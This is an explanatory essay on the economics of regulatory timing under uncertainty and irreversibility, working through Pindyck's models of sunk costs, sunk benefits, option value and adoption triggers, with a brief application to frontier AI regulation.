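# When to regulate frontier AI if both compliance costs and harm are irreversible

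## The regulator's choice and its two irreversibilities

A government considering a rule against some harm, such as a carbon tax or a limit on power station emissions, may not know how serious the harm is but expect to know more in a few years. Either regulating now or waiting may have irreversible effects. Companies that buy equipment to comply cannot get their money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, and harm that builds up while the government waits may be permanent. Environmental economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for wilderness, acid rain and climate change. It now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

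A regulator who adopts a rule today gives up the chance to adopt it next year with another year's evidence. Adopting the rule today can therefore be better than never adopting it but worse than adopting it next year.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this. The economist Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, takes a carbon tax as the example. The tax distorts prices, which is a cost to society year after year. It also leads households and firms to burn less fuel, which reduces warming and the damage from warming. The analyst adds up the expected costs and the expected benefits, discounts both to present values, and recommends the tax if the benefits are larger. Economists who disagree usually disagree about the size of the costs and benefits or about the discount rate. However, the calculation sets the tax only against having no tax, and it leaves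 out three conditions that Pindyck finds in most environmental problems:

- Uncertainty: nobody knows how far temperatures will rise or what the rise will cost.
- Irreversibility: some of the damage is permanent, and so is some of the spending on preventing it.
- The possibility of delay: a government can usually wait, or begin with something limited.

The timing of a decision matters only when its consequences are uncertain, it is hard to undo, and the decision-maker can wait and learn more. Suppose people knew exactly what a wilderness would be worth in each of the next 200 years, and what a ski resort on the same land would earn. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) points out that one calculation would then settle the matter, and nobody would later wish to undo the choice. If the choice were easy to undo, a government could act on its best guess and correct it later.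 *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that a government gains nothing by waiting if no further information can reduce its uncertainty.

### The 1974 argument

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France published the founding argument, which was about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can by itself lower an activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

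A small example shows why. A government owns a valley that it can either develop or preserve, and development is irreversible. Next period, a developed valley will be worth 60. A preserved valley will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, perhaps depending on whether its plants contain something valuable. The government will learn the preserved valley's value before it decides again next period.

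If the government has to decide now, it compares 60 for development with an average of 50 for preservation, so it develops and gets 60. If it leaves the valley alone for now, it can use what it learns. Half the time the valley proves to be worth 100 as wilderness, and the government preserves it. The other half of the time the valley proves worthless as wilderness, and the government develops it and gets 60. Waiting is therefore worth the average of 100 and 60, which is 80. The option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, which here is the difference between 80 and 60, or 20.

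Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Write P for the uncertain worth of the preserved valley and E for an average over the possible outcomes. Then

option value = E[max(60, P)] − max(60, E[P]) = 80 − 60 = 20.

The first term is the average result when the government makes its best choice after learning, and the second is the best average result it can get by choosing without learning. The difference is never negative, because the government can ignore what it learns. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about the average result and still does better to wait.

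Developing today is justified only if the extra income it brings in during the present period exceeds the 20. Suppose that income is 15. Developing today is then worth 75, while holding off is worth 80, so holding off is better. An analyst who works only with averages will wrongly recommend development, because they will value holding off at 60.

With different numbers, the option value can disappear. If the preserved valley will be worth either 45 or 55, its value is still uncertain and still averages 50, but development at 60 is worth more in both cases. Waiting to learn the valley's value is then worth nothing, because the information would never change the decision. The fact that a step is irreversible is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Pindyck states the condition more generally, saying that irreversibility affects today's decision if it would constrain what people want to do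 later under some plausible outcome.

Economists call this result the irreversibility effect. A rational decision-maker should commit less today when a commitment cannot be undone and more information is coming, and there is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information their subjects could expect before a later choice, and the subjects' decisions strongly supported Henry's prediction.

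The effect has limits. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the government could learn the valley's worth only by developing part of it, it would learn nothing by waiting. Arrow and Fisher also treated development as all or nothing. Later work found that the effect need not hold where a government can choose how much to develop and benefits are not proportional to the amount developed.

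"Option value" has several meanings in this literature. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher called their quantity "quasi-option value" because environmental economists already used "option value" for something else, the gap between what people would pay now to keep a future benefit available and the benefit they can expect on average. That gap depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative. Writers on business investment then used "option value" for the value of being able to postpone a project. Fisher argues that this is formally the same as quasi-option value, while the OECD chapter follows a later analysis that treats the two as related but distinct. Pindyck uses "option value" for any opportunity cost or benefit that comes from irreversibility and uncertainty together, which is the most convenient usage here.

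The option value is also not necessarily large. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of tropical forest in Costa Rica justified conserving more of it. But allowing for that uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

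The argument about the valley also applies to pollution, except that the irreversible step is often the government's failure to act rather than something it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, use the example of a lake where nutrients from sewage make algae multiply and trout decline. If a town treats its sewage early enough, the trout may recover after many years. If it waits too long, another species may replace the trout, which may not return even when the water is nearly clean again. An authority that controls the pollution now can let it resume if it later learns that the lake was never near the danger point, but if it does nothing and the lake changes for good, it cannot reverse the change. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that the prospect of better information can strengthen the case for acting early.

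This reasoning depends on control being easy to abandon. But control in their model means, for instance, building a treatment plant. A town that finds it did not need the plant can stop running it and save the operating costs, but it cannot recover the construction costs. Their general formula can account for this. It takes the value of future information if the authority controls pollution today and subtracts the value of that information if it does not. A positive result strengthens the case for early control, and a negative result weakens it. If the authority can abandon control without losing money, information is useful after control begins because the authority can respond to good news by stopping. If most of the money is already spent, stopping saves little, so the same news is worth less.

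Research on business investment had developed this second line of thought separately. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, writes that firms cannot recover most of their investment spending but can postpone it. A company deciding whether to build a factory may therefore do better to wait and see where prices go, even if the factory looks profitable on average. It can then build if prices rise and keep its money if they fall.

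A rule that forces sunk spending is a commitment of the same kind, made on behalf of society. Suppose a rule obliges firms to spend 40 on equipment that has no other use. Next period the harm it prevents will prove to be either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Adopting the rule today yields 50 on average for an outlay of 40, a net gain of 10, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves it. A regulator who waits until the answer is known will adopt the rule only if the harm is 100, for a net gain of 60. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 30. The option value is again 20, but this time it favours delay. (The example assumes that the harm has not started by then and that the equipment still works if bought later. Any lasting damage done during the wait would have to be set against the 20.)

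Pindyck (1995), in *Sunk costs and sunk benefits in environmental policy*, calls the two irreversibilities sunk costs and sunk benefits. A sunk cost is spending that society cannot recover if the government later withdraws the rule. It can be a purchase of machinery or a stream of payments, such as the higher price a power company pays once it has committed itself to low-sulfur coal, or the wages and enjoyment that people forgo when a government keeps a resort out of a wilderness. A sunk benefit is lasting harm that society avoids by acting now and could not avoid by acting later. The harm need not be permanent. Greenhouse gases eventually leave the atmosphere, but so slowly that even drastic cuts in emissions would take many years to lower their concentration.

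Pindyck treats the sunk cost of a policy as an opportunity cost of adopting it now, because adoption gives up the chance to wait. An analysis that leaves this cost out will be too favourable to the policy. He treats the sunk benefit as a negative opportunity cost, and leaving it out makes the analysis too unfavourable. A regulator may therefore be right to postpone a rule that passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, or to adopt one that fails it.

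Whether the regulator should worry about good or bad news also depends on which kind of irreversibility is present. Suppose a pollutant stays in the air for decades but firms can easily discard their equipment. If the pollutant proves harmless, the government relaxes the limit and little is lost. If it proves worse than expected, the government cannot remove what has already accumulated. Pindyck calls this a "bad-news principle" because only the possibility of bad news changes what the government should do today. Now suppose the pollutant disperses within days but the equipment lasts for decades. If the news is bad, the government can tighten the limit and the air clears. If the news is good, firms are left with equipment they did not need. A "good news principle" then applies, and the first limit should be looser.

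Surveys have found both attitudes among the public. The OECD chapter reports that Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked a small sample of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. In effect, respondents wanted more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup as compensation for giving up another year to learn what it was worth to them. By contrast, Strazzera and colleagues (2010) found that residents near a coastal wetland in Sardinia would pay more for plans that avoided irreversible changes while there was still something to learn.

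Uncertainty is not in itself an argument for waiting or for acting. Greater uncertainty raises both the opportunity cost and the opportunity benefit of adopting a policy early, and so does faster resolution of that uncertainty. The net effect therefore depends on the particular problem.

### Frontier AI

Only a few companies build frontier AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A frontier rule typically requires such a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving someone real help in making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. It may also require the developer to protect its models from theft, report serious incidents, and publish a safety framework, which states which capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Much of this began as voluntary practice. Anthropic published such a framework in September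 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. Lawmakers in the European Union and California later turned parts of the practice into legal duties. This order matters when calculating what a rule costs, because the total should exclude money that a developer would have spent anyway.

Both sides of the debate about AI rules appeal to irreversibility, though they seldom use the word. Those who favour waiting argue that developers must pay for compliance staff and security systems before anyone knows whether they are needed, that product launches slip while competitors move ahead, and that a law is hard to repeal once institutions have grown up around it. Those who favour acting early argue that a developer cannot recall open weights (model parameters published for download) from people who have copied them, and that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic or the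 loss of human control over very capable systems, could be so large that there would be no second chance to prevent them. Both arguments depend on how much of the cost is sunk and how much of the harm is permanent, and it is not obvious how much of either is.

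## Comparing a rule now with a rule later

The valley and the equipment rule each involved one irreversibility, so in each case the option value could favor only one choice. Most real rules involve both a sunk cost and a sunk benefit. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) includes both in a model where a government can adopt a pollution rule either today or on a fixed later date. The model is simple enough to work through by hand and see how much each assumption matters.

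### The model

The rule concerns a stock pollutant, which does damage through its accumulated amount and fades only slowly after emissions stop. If M is the accumulated stock, E is emissions per year and δ is the decay rate, the stock changes over time at the rate

dM/dt = E − δM.

New emissions add to the stock, and natural decay removes a fraction δ of it each year. (Pindyck also includes a factor for the share of emissions the environment absorbs, but sets it to 1.) Each ton in the stock does θ dollars of harm a year.

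Emissions continue at their present level, E₀, unless society adopts the rule, which cuts them to zero immediately and permanently. Adoption has a sunk cost, K. As Pindyck explained in 1998, K can stand for the present value of a stream of payments, as long as adopting the rule commits society to making them.

The government knows how harmful a ton is today but not how harmful it will be later. From year T on, θ is equally likely to be low or high. The government learns which in year T and can then adopt the rule if it has not already.

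| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | Emissions without the rule | 300,000 tons a year |
| θ | Harm per ton per year: today, and on average later | $20 |
| | Harm per ton per year after T, if low | $10 |
| | Harm per ton per year after T, if high | $30 |
| δ | Decay rate | 0.02 a year |
| r | Discount rate | 0.04 a year |
| T | Length of the wait | 10 years |
| K | Sunk cost of the rule, valued at the time of adoption | $2 billion |

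These figures do not describe any particular pollutant. Pindyck notes that a decay rate of 0.02 is too high for greenhouse gases, whose rate he puts nearer 0.005, and too low for acid in lakes.

### The base case

It is easiest to start with a single ton. It does $20 of harm in its first year and a little less each year after that, because some of it decays. Later harm also counts for less because of discounting. Adding up all the years gives θ/(r + δ), which is 20/0.06, or about $333. Each year's emissions of 300,000 tons therefore do $100 million of harm over their lifetime. If emissions continue forever, that is $100 million for every future year, which is worth $2.5 billion today at a discount rate of 4%. Write B(θ) for the present value of the harm that society avoids by ending emissions for good:

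B(θ) = E₀θ / [r(r + δ)].

B is $2.5 billion at the average harm of $20 a ton, $1.25 billion at $10 and $3.75 billion at $30. The existing stock does the same harm whatever the government decides, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the rule is justified because its average benefit of $2.5 billion exceeds its $2 billion cost by $0.5 billion.

Suppose the government waits ten years. It should then adopt the rule only if B is larger than K, which requires harm of at least r(r + δ)K/E₀, or $16 a ton. It will therefore adopt the rule if harm turns out to be $30 and reject it if harm turns out to be $10.

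A government that acts now pays K for certain. One that waits pays K only half the time and ten years later, when a dollar counts for e^(−rT), or about 67 cents today. The difference is the opportunity cost of acting now, which Pindyck calls F_C:

F_C = K − ½Ke^(−rT) = K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion.

About half of this, $0.659 billion, is the saving from paying later. The other $0.670 billion reflects the chance of never having to pay.

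The opportunity benefit of acting now, F_B, is the harm that early action avoids and waiting does not. It has two parts. The first is the harm from the extra ten years of emissions, including the harm those tons go on doing after year ten. The second arises only if harm turns out to be low. A government that waited will then reject the rule, and emissions will continue indefinitely, doing some harm though less than the rule would cost to prevent. Together,

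F_B = B(20)(1 − e^(−rT)) + ½B(10)e^(−rT) = 0.824 + 0.419 = $1.243 billion.

The high-harm case has no third part, because the rule is in force after year ten whether the government acted early or waited.

The opportunity cost exceeds the opportunity benefit by $0.087 billion, so the government should wait, even though the rule passes the ordinary test. A direct calculation confirms this. If harm is high, adopting the rule at year ten yields $3.75 billion − $2 billion = $1.75 billion. High harm has a 50% chance, and the gain is ten years away, so waiting is worth $0.587 billion today, compared with $0.5 billion for acting now.

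### Changing the decay rate, the discount rate and the wait

An advantage of $0.087 billion is small for a rule that costs $2 billion, and modest changes to the inputs can reverse it. The first two rows of the table below are Pindyck's own results. The other rows use his formulas with different discount rates and waiting times. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Change from the base case | F_C | F_B | Better choice |
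|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Decay rate of 0.01 | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| Discount rate of 0.03 | 1.259 | 1.778 | Act now, by 0.518 |
| Discount rate of 0.05 | 1.393 | 0.934 | Wait, by 0.459 |
| Wait of 5 years | 1.181 | 0.965 | Wait, by 0.216 |
| Wait of 20 years | 1.551 | 1.658 | Act now, by 0.107 |

Halving the decay rate δ from 0.02 to 0.01 makes the harm more irreversible, because half of a given stock then takes about 69 years to disappear instead of about 35. Each ton emitted during the wait does more harm, so the sunk benefit of acting now grows while the sunk cost stays the same. The two balance at a decay rate of about 0.016. If the pollutant vanished almost as soon as firms emitted it, F_B would fall to zero and only the sunk cost would matter.

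The discount rate has an even larger effect. A higher rate favours waiting because it increases the gain from postponing the cost and reduces the present value of avoiding harm decades ahead. At 5%, the average benefit falls to $1.71 billion, so the rule fails even the ordinary test. People who agree about both irreversibilities may therefore still disagree about whether to act now, only because they use different discount rates.

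Pindyck chose the ten-year wait arbitrarily, but its length also affects the result. The government learns the same thing whether it waits five years or twenty, but a longer wait means more pollution and a later benefit. With the other inputs unchanged, waiting is better only if the government learns the answer within about 14 years. Anyone arguing for delay therefore needs to estimate when the information will come, as well as give a reason to expect it.

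### The good news principle

Pindyck next makes the harm more uncertain without changing its average. After year ten, a ton does either $0 or $40 of harm a year instead of $10 or $30. The ordinary calculation still gives a gain of $0.5 billion, and F_C is still $1.330 billion. But F_B falls to $0.824 billion, because emissions can continue at no cost if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Waiting is now better by $0.506 billion, and still better by $0.341 billion with the lower decay rate of 0.01.

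The argument for early action has become weaker even though the worst case has become worse. This again follows from the good news principle, by which the value of waiting depends only on the low-harm outcome.

The idea comes from research on business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, considers an investor who can commit to a project now or wait for more information. The investor should commit only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from a mistaken commitment, which is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its average size. The size of the gains in good outcomes does not affect this comparison because, as Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, once good news arrives, the investor collects the same profits from then on whether they invested early or waited.

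For a regulator, the investment is the money that a rule forces firms to spend. That spending turns out to be a mistake if the pollutant is nearly harmless, so bad news about the investment is good news about the pollutant, and Bernanke's "bad news principle" becomes a good news principle for pollution control.

Bernanke's comparison gives the same answers as Pindyck's formulas and is easier to follow. In the base case, delay costs $0.824 billion in extra harm but saves $0.659 billion by postponing payment, for a net cost of $0.165 billion. If harm turns out to be low, a government that acted early has spent $2 billion for a continuing benefit worth $1.25 billion, a loss of $0.75 billion. The expected loss is $0.251 billion after allowing for the 50% probability of low harm and ten years of discounting. That exceeds the net cost of delay by $0.087 billion, as before. If the low-harm outcome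 is instead zero harm, the loss is the whole $2 billion and the expected loss is $0.670 billion, while the net cost of delay is unchanged.

Severe outcomes still matter under this principle. If harm proves to be high, a government that waited will regret ten years of irreversible emissions. The model includes both that regret and the relief if harm proves to be low. Because harm in the model is proportional to the stock, the two can be averaged, and the extra emissions cost $0.824 billion however far apart the outcomes are, provided their average stays at $20.

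Suppose instead that high harm rises to $40 while low harm stays at $10. The average is then $25, and if today's harm is also $25, as the model requires, the extra ten years of emissions cost $1.030 billion. F_B rises to $1.449 billion, and acting now is better by about $0.12 billion. Acting now becomes the better choice once high harm reaches about $34.

Pindyck points out in his 2006 review that the possibility of a catastrophe usually raises the expected benefit of controlling pollution, which is a reason for more control. To find the effect of uncertainty alone, an analyst has to hold that expected benefit fixed. Someone who argues for early action because the harm could be worse than people think may well be right, but that argument depends on raising the average expected harm. If the harm is equally likely to be less serious than people think, the average does not change and the added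 uncertainty favours waiting.

### If the government can repeal the rule

So far, the government could not get any of the $2 billion back. Now suppose that at year ten it can repeal a rule it adopted today and regain or save a fraction φ (the recoverable share) of K.

The right to repeal is valuable only if the government would use it. Even at $10 a ton, the emissions allowed by repeal would do $1.25 billion of harm, so repeal is worthwhile only if it recovers more than that, which requires a recoverable share, φ, above 0.625. If φ is smaller, the government would keep the rule even after good news, and the earlier results still hold.

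Pindyck takes φ = 0.9, so that repeal recovers $1.8 billion. This changes both sides of the comparison:

- The opportunity cost of acting now falls by ½φKe^(−rT), the expected value of the money recovered. It goes from $1.330 billion to $0.726 billion.
- The opportunity benefit falls from $1.243 billion to $0.824 billion. If harm proves to be low, emissions now continue after year ten on either course, so early action no longer prevents them.

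Acting now is then better by $0.098 billion. The right to repeal reduces the cost of acting now by the money that repeal recovers, and reduces the benefit by the harm that repeal allows. Both reductions occur only if harm is low at year ten, so they have the same probability and discounting. The cost falls by more because a government will repeal only when the money is worth more than the harm. In this model, the right to repeal can therefore strengthen the case for acting now but never weaken it.

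The full comparison with repeal is

F_C − F_B = K[1 − ½(1 + φ)e^(−rT)] − B(20)(1 − e^(−rT)).

Setting this to zero gives a break-even recoverable share of about 0.754. Pindyck calculates it for harm of $0 or $40, but the formula uses only the average harm, so the result also holds for $10 or $30. If φ is between 0.625 and 0.754, the government would repeal the rule after good news, but it should still wait before adopting it. A small recoverable share helps little, since with harm of $0 or $40 and φ = 0.1, waiting is still better by $0.438 billion.

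If the whole cost is recoverable, the expression simplifies to (K − B(20))(1 − e^(−rT)). The government should then act now whenever the average benefit exceeds the cost, which is the ordinary cost-benefit test. The ordinary test therefore gives the wrong timing here only because some of the cost is sunk.

Uncertainty about harm also matters less when the recoverable share is high. When φ is 0.9, acting now is still better by $0.098 billion even if the range of harm widens to $0 or $40. The most that society can lose by acting early is the unrecovered $0.2 billion, however harmless the pollutant proves to be. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, find the same pattern for a company that can buy more equipment later or sell what it has. Making very good outcomes better or very bad outcomes worse does not affect what the company should do today,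 because it would already expand in the good cases and sell in the bad ones. Only the outcomes in between affect the decision, which they call a "Goldilocks principle".

Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, point out that the value of waiting comes from being able to act later, not from irreversibility itself. They compare this ability to a call option, the right to buy something at a set price. Being able to undo an investment is like a put option, the right to sell, and it favours acting now. Irreversibility removes the put option, leaving only the call option's incentive to wait.

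Waiting is therefore worth less if acting later will be harder or more expensive. In the base case, waiting loses its advantage if the rule would cost about 13% more in ten years than today. Supporters of early rules often argue that an industry is easier to regulate before it has grown, and this threshold is one way to quantify their argument.

### How much of the cost is recoverable

The recoverable share, φ, depends partly on how a rule imposes its costs. Pindyck notes that φ can be high when K is a stream of payments that would stop on repeal. Suppose a rule costs $80 million a year forever, which has a present value of $2 billion at 4%, and firms can stop paying at any time. Repeal at year ten saves all future payments, which are again worth $2 billion at that date, so φ is 1. The earlier payments can't be recovered, but they paid for ten years without emissions. A rule that requires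 $2 billion of specialised equipment on the first day has the same present value but a φ near zero. The two rules are equally good by the ordinary test, but the government should adopt the first now and postpone the second.

Pindyck expects firms to put off some long-lived investments until they know whether the rule will be repealed, which would raise φ. These delays would probably also mean smaller cuts in emissions during the first ten years, which the model does not account for.

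A more serious difficulty is that governments may not repeal rules when they should. Pindyck argues that adopting or changing a policy has large sunk political costs, and he gives the US Clean Air Act as an example of a policy that is hard to reverse. With φ = 0.9, acting now is worth $0.087 billion less than waiting if the rule would never be repealed. If the government were certain to repeal an unnecessary rule, the value of acting now would rise by $0.184 billion. Acting now is therefore better only if the government would repeal an unnecessary rule more than about 47% of the time.

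### Adopting part of a rule

The model so far has allowed only two choices, eliminating all emissions or none. This limit doesn't matter when every ton costs the same to eliminate and does the same damage, because if any cut is worth making, so is a complete one. Usually, though, later cuts cost more than earlier ones. Pindyck considers a case in which permanently cutting emissions by one ton a year costs $4,000 for the first ton and $16,000 for the last, for a total of $3 billion to eliminate all 300,000 tons.

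A government that must decide today should cut about 108,000 tons a year, for a net gain of $234 million. If it waits, it should cut 212,500 tons when harm is high and only about 4,000 when harm is low. Waiting is better by $68 million. If the first ton costs $1,000 instead of $4,000, larger cuts are worthwhile at every level of harm, and acting now is better by $76 million.

Pindyck allows only one cut, either now or later. A government could also make the cheap cuts now and decide about the expensive ones at year ten. Suppose the second round of cuts continues from where the first stopped. With the original costs, the best plan is to cut about 56,000 tons now and increase the total to 212,500 if harm proves to be high. This is worth about $0.34 billion, compared with $0.30 billion for waiting and $0.23 billion for a single cut today. The cheapest cuts are worth making even if harm is low,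 so the government would not regret them whatever it learned later. If a rule has parts that can be adopted separately, the government should decide the timing of each part on its own.

### Doing the calculation for another rule

Pindyck's formulas can be rearranged into a single test that applies to other rules and other probabilities. Let p be the probability that the rule will prove unnecessary, B the average benefit of adopting it now, and L the loss to a government that adopted it and then found it unnecessary. For a rule that passes the ordinary test, acting now is better than waiting until year T if

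(B − K)(1 − e^(−rT)) > pLe^(−rT).

In the base case, the left side, the cost of delay, is $0.165 billion, and the right side, the expected mistake, is $0.251 billion. The test assumes that harm is proportional to the accumulated stock, that information arrives whether or not the government acts, and that the government has only one later date to decide. If it can adopt the rule at any time, it needs a trigger, a level of harm at which to act. The steps are as follows.

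1. Choose a realistic later date, T, and describe what the government will know by then that it does not know now.
2. Estimate K, the present value of the costs that the rule would cause. Leave out anything that firms would have spent anyway.
3. Estimate the benefit of the rule if harm proves to be low and if it proves to be high. Both figures depend on how long the harm lasts, so a slower decay rate raises them. Weight them by their probabilities to get the average, B.
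4. Check whether the information could change the decision. If the rule would be worth its cost even with low harm, there is nothing to gain by waiting.
5. Work out the loss, L. Without repeal, it is K minus the benefit at low harm. If the government would in fact repeal the rule, it is the unrecovered cost, (1 − φ)K. Use whichever is smaller, and use the first if repeal is unlikely in practice.
6. Compare the two sides of the test. Then change one input at a time to find the value at which the answer reverses, and ask whether the evidence places the true value clearly on one side of it.

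## Setting a trigger when a rule can be adopted at any time

A government is rarely limited to two dates for adopting a rule. It can act in any month, and the uncertainty may never end. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a quantity that moves unpredictably and decides when to take a single step that ends the wait. For example, a homeowner who gets a new offer every week might accept the first one above a price chosen in advance. The solution is a level of the quantity rather than a date, because nobody knows when the quantity will reach that level. A regulator would use that level as the trigger for adopting the rule.

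### Harm that keeps changing

Pindyck worked out such a trigger in the 1998 draft, which appeared in a journal in 2000. The example keeps the emissions, decay rate, discount rate and sunk cost of the two-date model's base case, and damage is again proportional to the stock. What differs is θ, the yearly harm per ton, which now changes all the time:

dθ = αθ dt + σθ dz.

The first term is a steady trend of α a year, and the second is a random shock that averages zero. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of one year's percentage change. If α is zero and σ is 0.2, next year's harm will on average equal today's, and will be within roughly 20% of today's level about two-thirds of the time. Economists often model share prices with the same process.

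The government knows the current harm but not how it will change, and the range of possibilities widens the further ahead it looks. New farming techniques might make a warmer climate less harmful, or population growth might make it more so. Pindyck modeled harm this way after finding that assessments of the harm from global warming, acid rain and species extinction keep changing, with little evidence that the uncertainty will ever be resolved.

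### The two conditions that fix the trigger

Until the government adopts the rule, society faces the harm from future emissions, but it also holds an option to adopt the rule later. Adoption ends both. With no trend in θ, the present value of the harm from future emissions is B(θ) = E₀θ/[r(r + δ)], as before. The value of the option turns out to have the form Aθ^γ, where A is a constant still to be found and

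γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

This exponent is always greater than 1 and falls towards 1 as volatility rises. Two conditions determine the remaining unknowns, A and the trigger θ*.

- Value matching: at the trigger, holding the option is worth exactly as much as using it, so A(θ*)^γ = B(θ*) − K.
- Smooth pasting: at the trigger, the two values also change at the same rate as harm changes, so γA(θ*)^(γ−1) = B(θ*)/θ*. If the rates differed, the government could do better with a slightly higher or lower trigger.

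Multiplying the second condition by θ* and substituting the first gives γ[B(θ*) − K] = B(θ*), and therefore

B(θ*) = [γ/(γ − 1)] × K.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves the rule as soon as B equals K. Under uncertainty the benefit has to exceed the cost by the multiplier γ/(γ − 1). Since B is proportional to θ, the trigger rises by the same multiplier:

θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × r(r + δ)K/E₀.

In the example, the ordinary trigger is $16 a ton. At a volatility of 20%, γ and the multiplier both equal 2, which raises the trigger to $32. Today's harm of $20 exceeds the ordinary trigger but is well below the $32 needed to justify adoption.

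Comparing several triggers shows why $32 is the best one. When γ is 2, a dollar society gains when harm first reaches θ* is worth (20/θ*)² dollars today. This factor accounts for the delay and the chance that harm never gets that high. The rows below apply it to Pindyck's figures, with amounts in billions of dollars except in the first and third columns.

| Adopt when harm reaches | Net gain at that point | Value today of $1 at that point | Value today of the plan |
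|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (now) | 0.500 | $1.00 | 0.500 |
| $25 | 1.125 | $0.64 | 0.720 |
| $32 | 2.000 | $0.39 | 0.781 |
| $40 | 3.000 | $0.25 | 0.750 |
| $50 | 4.250 | $0.16 | 0.680 |

A higher trigger means a larger gain on adoption but a longer and less certain wait for it. Waiting for the best trigger, $32, is worth $0.781 billion, against $0.5 billion for acting now. If harm has no trend, the chance that it ever rises from $20 to $32 is 20/32, or 62.5%. In the other 37.5% of cases, the government never adopts the rule and never pays for it, and these cases make waiting worthwhile, as the good news principle would suggest. The trigger doesn't need to be exactly right. Choosing $25 or $40 loses less than a tenth of the value, whereas acting at once loses more than a third.

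### What raises and lowers the trigger

The next table gives the trigger at different volatilities, first with the original decay rate and then for a pollutant that never decays. Pindyck reports $32, about $60 and about $101, and the same formula gives the other figures.

| Volatility | Multiplier | Trigger, decay rate 0.02 | Trigger, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | $16.00 | $10.67 |
| 10% | 1.42 | $22.74 | $15.16 |
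| 20% | 2.00 | $32.00 | $21.33 |
| 40% | 3.73 | $59.71 | $39.81 |
| 60% | 6.34 | $101.47 | $67.65 |

In this example, adopting the rule at today's harm of $20 is right only if volatility is below about 6%.

A lower decay rate, δ, reduces the trigger because each ton does more harm over its lifetime. But δ does not appear in the multiplier, so uncertainty raises the required benefit by the same proportion however long the harm lasts. In the two-date model, halving the decay rate made acting now the better choice. Here, at a volatility of 20%, the government should wait even if the harm is fully irreversible, because the trigger of $21.33 is still above $20.

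This result arises in the model because adopting the rule commits society to the whole cost permanently, while waiting commits it only to the next moment's emissions, after which the government can choose again. Pindyck concedes that treating all of the cost as sunk may be extreme. *The Effects of Irreversibilities on the Optimal Timing of Pollution Control Policies* (Fujita, 2005) uses a similar model and also finds that irreversible investment delays a policy, and that the delay grows with uncertainty.

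The discount rate also has a large effect. At a volatility of 20%, the trigger rises from about $14 at a discount rate of 2% to about $57 at 6%. A one-point change in the discount rate moves the trigger about as much as a ten-point change in volatility. Pindyck argues that volatility still deserves more attention than it gets. Economists studying climate change use a fairly narrow range of discount rates, about 2% to 5%, while plausible volatilities vary far more. Most ordinary analyses also implicitly set volatility to zero.

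If harm per ton grows by 1% a year on average, the trigger is about $25 instead of $32 under the formula for the general case. The scale of emissions does not affect the trigger as long as the cost of the rule grows in proportion, so a government should not adopt such a rule earlier just because the industry is larger.

### Cutting emissions in steps

The $32 trigger applies to a rule that ends all emissions at once. Pindyck also considers costs that rise with the size of the cut, from $5,000 for permanently eliminating the first ton of annual emissions to $8,300 for the last. Eliminating all emissions still costs about $2 billion.

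Suppose first that the government can make only one cut, of any size. If volatility is 4.5%, it should act when harm reaches $17 and reduce emissions from 300,000 tons to about 111,000. At higher volatilities it should wait longer, and by the time it acts a larger cut is justified. Above about 6%, it should wait until eliminating all emissions is justified.

If the government can instead tighten the rule gradually, each ton has its own trigger, which is the ordinary trigger for that ton times the same multiplier. At a volatility of 20%, the first cut is worth making when harm reaches $24, and the last when it reaches about $40. At $32, a government limited to one cut would eliminate everything, while one that can act in steps would have eliminated about half. Acting in steps therefore means making the cheap cuts earlier and the expensive ones later.

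Cutting emissions in steps does not remove the reason to wait. Every one of these cuts would pass the ordinary test at today's $20, but none passes under the stepwise rule, because each small cut is itself a permanent commitment. Pindyck simulated 10,000 random paths of harm at each of several volatilities up to 15%, with a trend of 1% a year. Without uncertainty, emissions fell at once to about 70,000 tons and then gradually to zero. With more uncertainty, the first cut was smaller and average emissions after 20 years were higher. The average time to reach zero was longer than the median, because in some runs harm took a very long time to rise enough to justify the last cuts.

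### The 2011 corrections

For many pollutants, damage rises more than proportionally with the stock. If it rises with the square of the stock, the trigger depends on how much pollutant has already accumulated. The 1998 draft gave a formula for this case, using the same multiplier as before, but it is wrong. Framstad (2011), in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, showed that the published paper's solution is also wrong and that the correct one does not have the form the paper suggested. Framstad also gave a complete proof for proportional damage, so the triggers above are still correct.

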